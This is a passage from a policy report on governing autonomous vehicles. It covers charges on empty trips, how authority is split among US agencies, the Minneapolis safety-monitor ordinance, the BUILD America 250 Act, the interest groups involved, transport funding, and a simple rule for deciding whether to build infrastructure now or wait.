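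Private cars that can drive themselves home empty are new, and existing rules barely cover them. Parking fees give owners a reason to send their cars away, a daily entry charge may add nothing for a second trip into the zone that day, and a roadside camera cannot easily tell whether anyone is inside. Charging by distance, with or without a passenger, would remove the need to check. Harb and colleagues advise governments to act before such cars become common. Owners have not yet formed a habit of sending cars home empty, and with early charges the first buyers would know what an empty trip costs.

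## Who can change the system, who pays and when

New York City needed a state law and federal approval to introduce its congestion charge. The state legislature passed the law in 2019, and the Trump administration tried to withdraw the federal approval in February 2025, a month after charging began. A city that wanted to redesign its streets, prices and public transport around autonomous vehicles would need many more such agreements, because no single body controls the mobility system.

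### Who controls each part

At the federal level, NHTSA sets vehicle standards, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates companies that run lorries and coaches between states. States decide whether a driverless service may operate, and cities own most of the streets and kerbs it uses.

| Part of the system | Who controls it in the United States | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
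| Vehicle design | NHTSA | Manufacturers |
| Permission to run a driverless service | State agencies | Operators |
| Local streets, kerbs and signals | Cities and counties; states on many main roads | Taxpayers |
| Electricity supply | Power companies, under state regulators | Electricity customers |
| Mobile networks | Phone companies, using spectrum from the FCC | Subscribers |

San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 involved most of these bodies. PG&E ran the substation that burned, the city ran the signals, phone companies ran the masts, and Waymo ran its cars under state permits. California's Public Utilities Commission has some authority over these companies but does not run the city's signals. Each body could prepare for its own failures, but no single agency was responsible for a plan covering them all.

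States also differ in how much authority over autonomous vehicles they leave to cities. Ahsan and colleagues report that Pennsylvania, like Texas, forbids municipalities to make their own rules for these vehicles, and that local agencies in California have very little authority. Washington, D.C., which has many of a state's powers, requires a human safety driver and can order vehicles off the road for special events.

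A city still controls its streets when its state bans local vehicle rules. It can add a bus lane, move a loading bay or change parking prices. Riggs (2020) argues in *A Policy Framework for the Future of Automated Mobility* that cities should concentrate on such matters, including charging points and road maintenance, because they have long experience with them. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, many cities focused on vehicle safety instead. That year, only 75 of the 600 largest American cities discussed autonomous vehicles in their planning documents.

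This is good advice for a city that cannot regulate the vehicles. But a city cannot make a company hire enough remote staff by managing its kerbs, so it still depends on the state for some of the rules that matter most to its fire department.

### What China's government can and cannot order

China's government can order more of the work at once than an American city can. Five ministries, responsible for industry, policing, natural resources, housing and transport, jointly chose the 20 cities for vehicle-road-cloud integration. The state also owns the main phone companies and nearly all of the electricity grid. An American mayor who wanted sensors at every junction would have to find the money, negotiate for power and data links, and rely on carmakers to install receivers.

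Central direction has solved only part of the problem. Public bodies pay most of the running costs, yet some local systems do not match, some equipment is unused, and few new cars have the radio needed to use it.

China is moving towards making vehicle communication radios compulsory. NHTSA proposed a similar requirement for new American cars in 2017 and withdrew it in 2023. A government that can compel both carmakers and cities to install equipment can stop each from waiting for the other, but it can also commit the whole country to equipment that turns out to be unnecessary.

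The American division of powers makes a national roadside network very difficult to build. It has hindered robotaxis less, because a company that puts everything it needs in the car can start in any state that allows it. This may partly explain why the United States has changed its roads so little for autonomous vehicles.

### The Minneapolis ordinance

Minnesota has no state law on autonomous cars, so in 2026 four of the 13 members of Minneapolis's city council proposed an ordinance. It would have required every autonomous vehicle to carry a licensed driver with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that this "safety monitor" would earn at least the minimum wage. Waymo had begun testing in the city in November 2025 with fewer than ten cars, all with a person in the driver's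 seat.

The council adopted the ordinance by seven votes to six on 1 October, according to the timeline in Mill City Hall's *Waymo, Big Tech and Democracy* (2026). Mayor Jacob Frey, who wanted the state to take the lead, vetoed it the next day. On 15 October seven members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine they needed.

Supporters were mainly concerned about jobs, though they also raised safety and traffic. North Star Policy Action, a union-backed think tank, estimated that about 12,000 people drive for ride-hailing companies in Minnesota, that they earn $209 million a year, and that $561 million of economic activity across the state depends on them. A state study had found that 61 percent of the drivers were immigrants. Council member Robin Wonsley accused large technology companies of coming to "steal thousands of jobs from immigrant workers".

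The earnings come to about $17,400 per driver, so many of them must drive part-time. The $561 million probably overstates what the state would lose, because some drivers would find other work and passengers who paid lower fares would spend the savings elsewhere. The think tank has a stronger point about who gains, since a fare that now supports a driver in Minneapolis would go largely to a company in California.

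Waymo's Adam Lane called the ordinance "a de facto ban on autonomous vehicles" and said that nearly 500 people had died in crashes in Minnesota in 2024. Jennifer Dunnam, who leads the National Federation of the Blind of Minnesota, told a public hearing that human drivers often refuse passengers with guide dogs. She understood the concern about jobs, but objected to protecting them with a "blanket prohibition" that ignored people who cannot drive. Council member Linea Palmisano did not think it was a city's place to protect a particular job, though she wanted to discuss how the new services should operate.

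Another opponent, Elizabeth Shaffer, said that no other American city had such a requirement. Washington, D.C. has a rule that is a close precedent, but officials there treat it as interim and also expect to write rules for driverless operation. Shaffer also complained that the sponsors would not wait for a full research report.

Lane's description of the ordinance is fair for a commercial service. If a car gave two rides an hour, a monitor earning a minimum wage of about $16 an hour would cost the operator roughly $8 per ride, on top of the cost of the technology meant to replace a human driver.

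A monitor could drive a stalled car out of the way, which would have prevented much of the trouble in San Francisco. Monitors are less certain to prevent crashes, because people find it hard to watch a system that rarely fails. The safety driver in the Uber car in Tempe was looking at a phone shortly before the collision. If the aim was to protect drivers' incomes, a charge on robotaxi rides to fund retraining or temporary support would have helped them without keeping the service from blind passengers. Minneapolis might have needed the state's permission to impose such a charge.

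The city may soon lose the chance to try again. An advisory council to Minnesota's governor has recommended legalising autonomous vehicles statewide without local regulation, according to Mill City Hall, a podcast whose hosts, including a former council member, criticise the idea.

### The BUILD America 250 Act

The BUILD America 250 Act, the main federal transport bill, would do little to settle disputes like the one in Minneapolis. It is a five-year, $580 billion bill for roads, public transport and railways. Its rules for automated driving cover commercial motor vehicles, which include lorries of at least 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), vehicles that carry many passengers, and those with hazardous loads. Most robotaxis fall outside this category, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *The BUILD America 250 Act*. So a city could still require a person in an ordinary robotaxi if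 its state allowed it.

The bill would create the first federal framework for autonomous lorries. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains its main provisions. The transport department would have two years to write a safety standard, and each manufacturer would have to show through a safety case that its lorry was at least as safe as one with a human driver. Vehicles carrying hazardous materials or mainly children would still need a human operator on board. Remote staff would have to work in the United States, and those who drive or act as a fallback would need commercial licences.

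Manufacturers would certify their own compliance, so a lot would depend on how closely officials examined the safety cases. According to Sidley, the manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 lorry would also take on a human driver's legal duties while the vehicle was driving itself. This would help someone injured in a crash, who would otherwise have to work out whether to blame the haulage company, the software developer or the manufacturer.

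The bill would also remove some rules that depend on having a driver. Today, when a lorry stops on a road, the driver must place warning triangles or similar devices around it within ten minutes, which is impossible if no one is on board. The bill would allow flashing beacons on the cab instead. AVIA, the autonomous vehicle industry's trade association, argues that beacons would be safer for human drivers too, because they would no longer have to walk beside traffic.

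Congressman Vince Fong, who sponsored the lorry provisions, says the bill would put a federal framework "over state laws requiring human drivers" (*Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*, 2026). The law firm Sidley finds that the bill would preempt (displace) much less state and local law, and would mainly confirm that an existing procedure for lorry rules also applies to automated lorries.

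Suppose a state required a human in every driverless lorry. Under that procedure, the FMCSA would first have to find that the rule was stricter than federal regulations or added to them. It would then have to find that the rule had no safety benefit, was incompatible with federal regulation, or placed an unreasonable burden on trade between states. A haulage company could not use the provision to challenge the rule in court by itself.

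The FMCSA has seldom used this power. In 2018 it overrode California's meal and rest break rules for lorry drivers, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision, partly by deferring to the agency's reading of the law. The Supreme Court ended such deference in 2024, so a similar decision would now be harder to defend. Sidley therefore expects states and cities to keep considerable freedom, although a determined federal agency could use the power more often.

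Wider preemption would need another law, such as the SELF DRIVE Act, which covers autonomous vehicles more broadly. That bill has stalled in a different House committee, because one committee handles the operation of lorries and another handles vehicle safety. Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026) reports that leading senators also blamed divided committee responsibilities for delays to their own transport bill.

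The House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026, but the full House has never voted on it. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and supporters would have to reintroduce it. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee next year, does not want to start from scratch because "we just don't have the time". The campaign group Transportation for America does want to start again. Its article *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) argues that up to a third of the committee's seats will change hands, so the new members should not inherit their predecessors' bill.

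### What the organised groups want

Operators want one set of national rules. In a 2025 survey cited by Ahsan and colleagues, more than 93 percent of chief executives in the industry called a federal framework the most important step towards safe deployment. Their case is strongest for lorries, which may cross several states in a day. A robotaxi usually stays in one metropolitan area, so its operator can adapt to local rules more easily.

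Free-market advocates want governments to let successful services grow. In R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, Steven Greenhut praises the state for allowing Waymo to expand from 6 counties to 18, and sees "really no downside". He cites the good crash record and regards the blocked streets in San Francisco as expected early problems. He argues that laws requiring a driver defeat the purpose of the technology.

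Greenhut is right that delay leads to avoidable injuries when the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. But expansion also caused problems, and two months after the article appeared, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of encounters with construction zones. The order showed that a regulator can correct a particular problem without closing the whole service. This supports Greenhut's preference for letting services start, provided the regulator keeps that power.

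NACTO, which represents city transport officials, wants streets to change before autonomous vehicles are common. It fears that city governments will otherwise build outdated values into new infrastructure. Its *Blueprint for Autonomous Urbanism*, from about 2019, gives priority to walking, cycling and public transport and proposes a limit of 25 miles an hour for autonomous vehicles in urban areas. It also urges cities to resist state and federal laws that would deny them data or control.

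NACTO overstated part of its case when it wrote that automation would bring no substantive safety gains without a comprehensive overhaul of the streets. Waymo's injury rates on existing streets are far below those of human drivers. NACTO's warnings about traffic and public transport have proved more accurate.

Labour groups are concerned about jobs, pay and safety. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Teamsters California sued the state's motor vehicle department over its new regulations. Bus drivers are also worried, and David Stiggers, who leads the union for more than 2,700 bus operators and mechanics in Minneapolis, expects automation to reach buses eventually.

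The lorry industry replies that it lacks drivers. Fong's office cites a shortage of 80,000 drivers in 2021 and expects it to double by 2030. A shortage would make automation less painful for workers overall, but it would not guarantee a job to a driver whose route becomes driverless. The BUILD America 250 Act would fund training and give labour groups seats on the committee that advises on new rules, but neither measure would preserve a driver's present wage.

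Safe-streets campaigners object to the same bill because it would spend more on highways and guarantee less for public transport. Wilson also reports their concern that it would speed the arrival of untested autonomous vehicles. Freemark (2026), in *Congress’s Transportation Reauthorization Bill Would Drastically Underfund Transit and Rail Projects*, expects it to reinforce dependence on cars. The Georgetown Climate Center projected that the bill's policies would lead to more than 1,050 additional road deaths a year, about as many as a million robotaxis might prevent if all of them operated in the United States. Both figures are rough projections, but they suggest that ordinary highway policy could cause as many deaths as autonomous vehicles prevent.

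### Who pays

Operators pay for their vehicles, maps, depots and staff. Taxpayers pay for roads and much of public transport, and in the United States part of that money is now uncertain. The 2021 infrastructure law guaranteed some funding five years in advance, but those guarantees ended on 30 September 2026. *Division J Coalition Urges Congress to Restore Guaranteed Transportation Funding* (Wood, 2026) puts the gap at $36.8 billion a year.

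Congress has passed a temporary extension that keeps the main surface transport programmes running until 11 December. The American Public Transportation Association calculates in *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026) that the extension cuts federal investment in public transport by 20 percent. A city that planned to prepare for robotaxis by improving its buses may therefore first have to replace lost federal money.

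Robotaxis contribute little through the federal petrol tax because most are electric. The tax is 18.4 cents a gallon, or about $440 a year for a petrol taxi driven 60,000 miles at 25 miles per gallon. The BUILD America 250 Act would introduce fees for electric and hybrid vehicles, but a flat annual fee, unlike a charge per mile, would be no higher for a busy robotaxi than for a private car that is rarely driven.

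Charges on robotaxis can influence how companies run their fleets, but they cannot pay for a redesign of the whole system. Even a substantial charge would raise only modest sums at first. Waymo drove about 16 million empty miles in California from July to September 2026. A fee of 50 cents on each of those miles would have raised $8 million, or $32 million over a year at that rate. By comparison, public transport has lost $4.25 billion a year in guaranteed federal money.

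The fairest way to split the cost depends on who benefits besides the operators. Taxpayers have good reason to pay for a crossing that everyone uses, while operators should pay most of the cost of equipment that only their cars can use. If no operator will contribute, the equipment may not be very useful.

### When to build and when to wait

A city may have to decide on new infrastructure before it knows whether vehicles will use it. Let C be the cost of building, p the chance that vehicles will use the result, and D the benefit lost by waiting to find out. Building now wastes C with probability 1 − p, so the expected waste is C(1 − p). Waiting loses D with probability p, so the expected loss is pD. Waiting is better when

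C(1 − p) > pD

Suppose a network of roadside transmitters costs 100 and has a 40 percent chance of being useful. If the city builds now, its expected waste is 100 × 0.6 = 60. If it waits, its expected loss is 0.4 × D, where D is the loss from delay if the network turns out to be useful. The city should build now only if D exceeds 60 / 0.4 = 150.

| Chance that vehicles will use it | Build now only if the benefit lost by waiting exceeds |
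|---|---|
| 20% | 400 |
| 40% | 150 |
| 60% | 67 |
| 80% | 25 |

This simple rule assumes that waiting gives a clear answer and that building later costs the same. But construction prices may rise, and the technology may become cheaper or obsolete. The rule also ignores the interest saved by waiting. If the city could postpone the spending for three years at 4 percent interest, the threshold would rise from 150 to about 161.

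The rule also treats p as fixed, although building transmitters may change it, because carmakers have more reason to fit a radio if transmitters already exist. If every city waits for the others, none learns anything. A small trial can solve part of this problem, because equipping a few well-chosen junctions may show whether the equipment works, for a fraction of the full cost.

Finally, the rule assumes that infrastructure has no value unless autonomous vehicles use it, which is often wrong. If a project costing 100 brings human drivers benefits worth 90, the city risks wasting only 10. At the same 40 percent chance, it should build now if D exceeds 15. If the benefits to human drivers alone exceed the cost, the city should build without trying to predict what autonomous vehicles will do.

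### Sorting the measures

| Timing | Measures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Clear markings, backup power for signals, digital work-zone notices | They help people even if few autonomous vehicles come |
| Later, after small trials | Sensors at every junction, reserved motorway lanes | They are expensive and of little other use |
| Early | Operating data, charges on empty miles, kerb rules, protected bus lanes | Opposition may grow with the fleets |

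Digital work-zone notices are a good example of a measure to take now, because a city can publish them without guessing which driving system will succeed. The federal transport department already supports a common data format for them, and navigation apps can also use them to warn human drivers.

Expensive equipment that only autonomous vehicles would use can usually wait, because vehicles are replaced slowly. NACTO calculated that even if every new vehicle were fully automated, such vehicles would take at least two decades to make up 90 percent of those on the road. This slow turnover is also a reason not to postpone safer streets. NACTO wrote that cities "need not, and in fact cannot, wait" for autonomous vehicles before pursuing their own safety goals.

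Cities should introduce charges and kerb rules early, because these cost little to introduce but can become harder to pass. Once thousands of households send their cars home empty to avoid parking fees, they will have a reason to vote against a charge on empty trips. A company that has planned its depots and fares around free road space will oppose it as well. Suppose the legal and administrative work for the charge costs 5 units today, and there is a 40 percent chance that empty trips become common. The city should then act now if waiting would add more than 7.5 units to that cost.

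Ride-hailing shows how quickly such interests can form. In 2016 voters in Austin upheld a city rule that required fingerprint checks for drivers, and Uber and Lyft stopped serving the city. A year later Texas replaced local rules with statewide ones, and both companies returned. A state can override a city that acts early, so the city needs allies in the legislature as well as a sound ordinance.

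Early rules can also stay in force after they stop being useful. American railways kept firemen on many diesel locomotives for years, though there was no boiler to tend, because unions defended the jobs. If Minneapolis had required monitors, those workers would have had a similar reason to defend the rule even if the cars no longer needed them. A city can reduce this risk by giving the rule an expiry date and stating in advance what evidence would lead it to relax the rule, such as two years of low crash rates and prompt removal of stalled cars.
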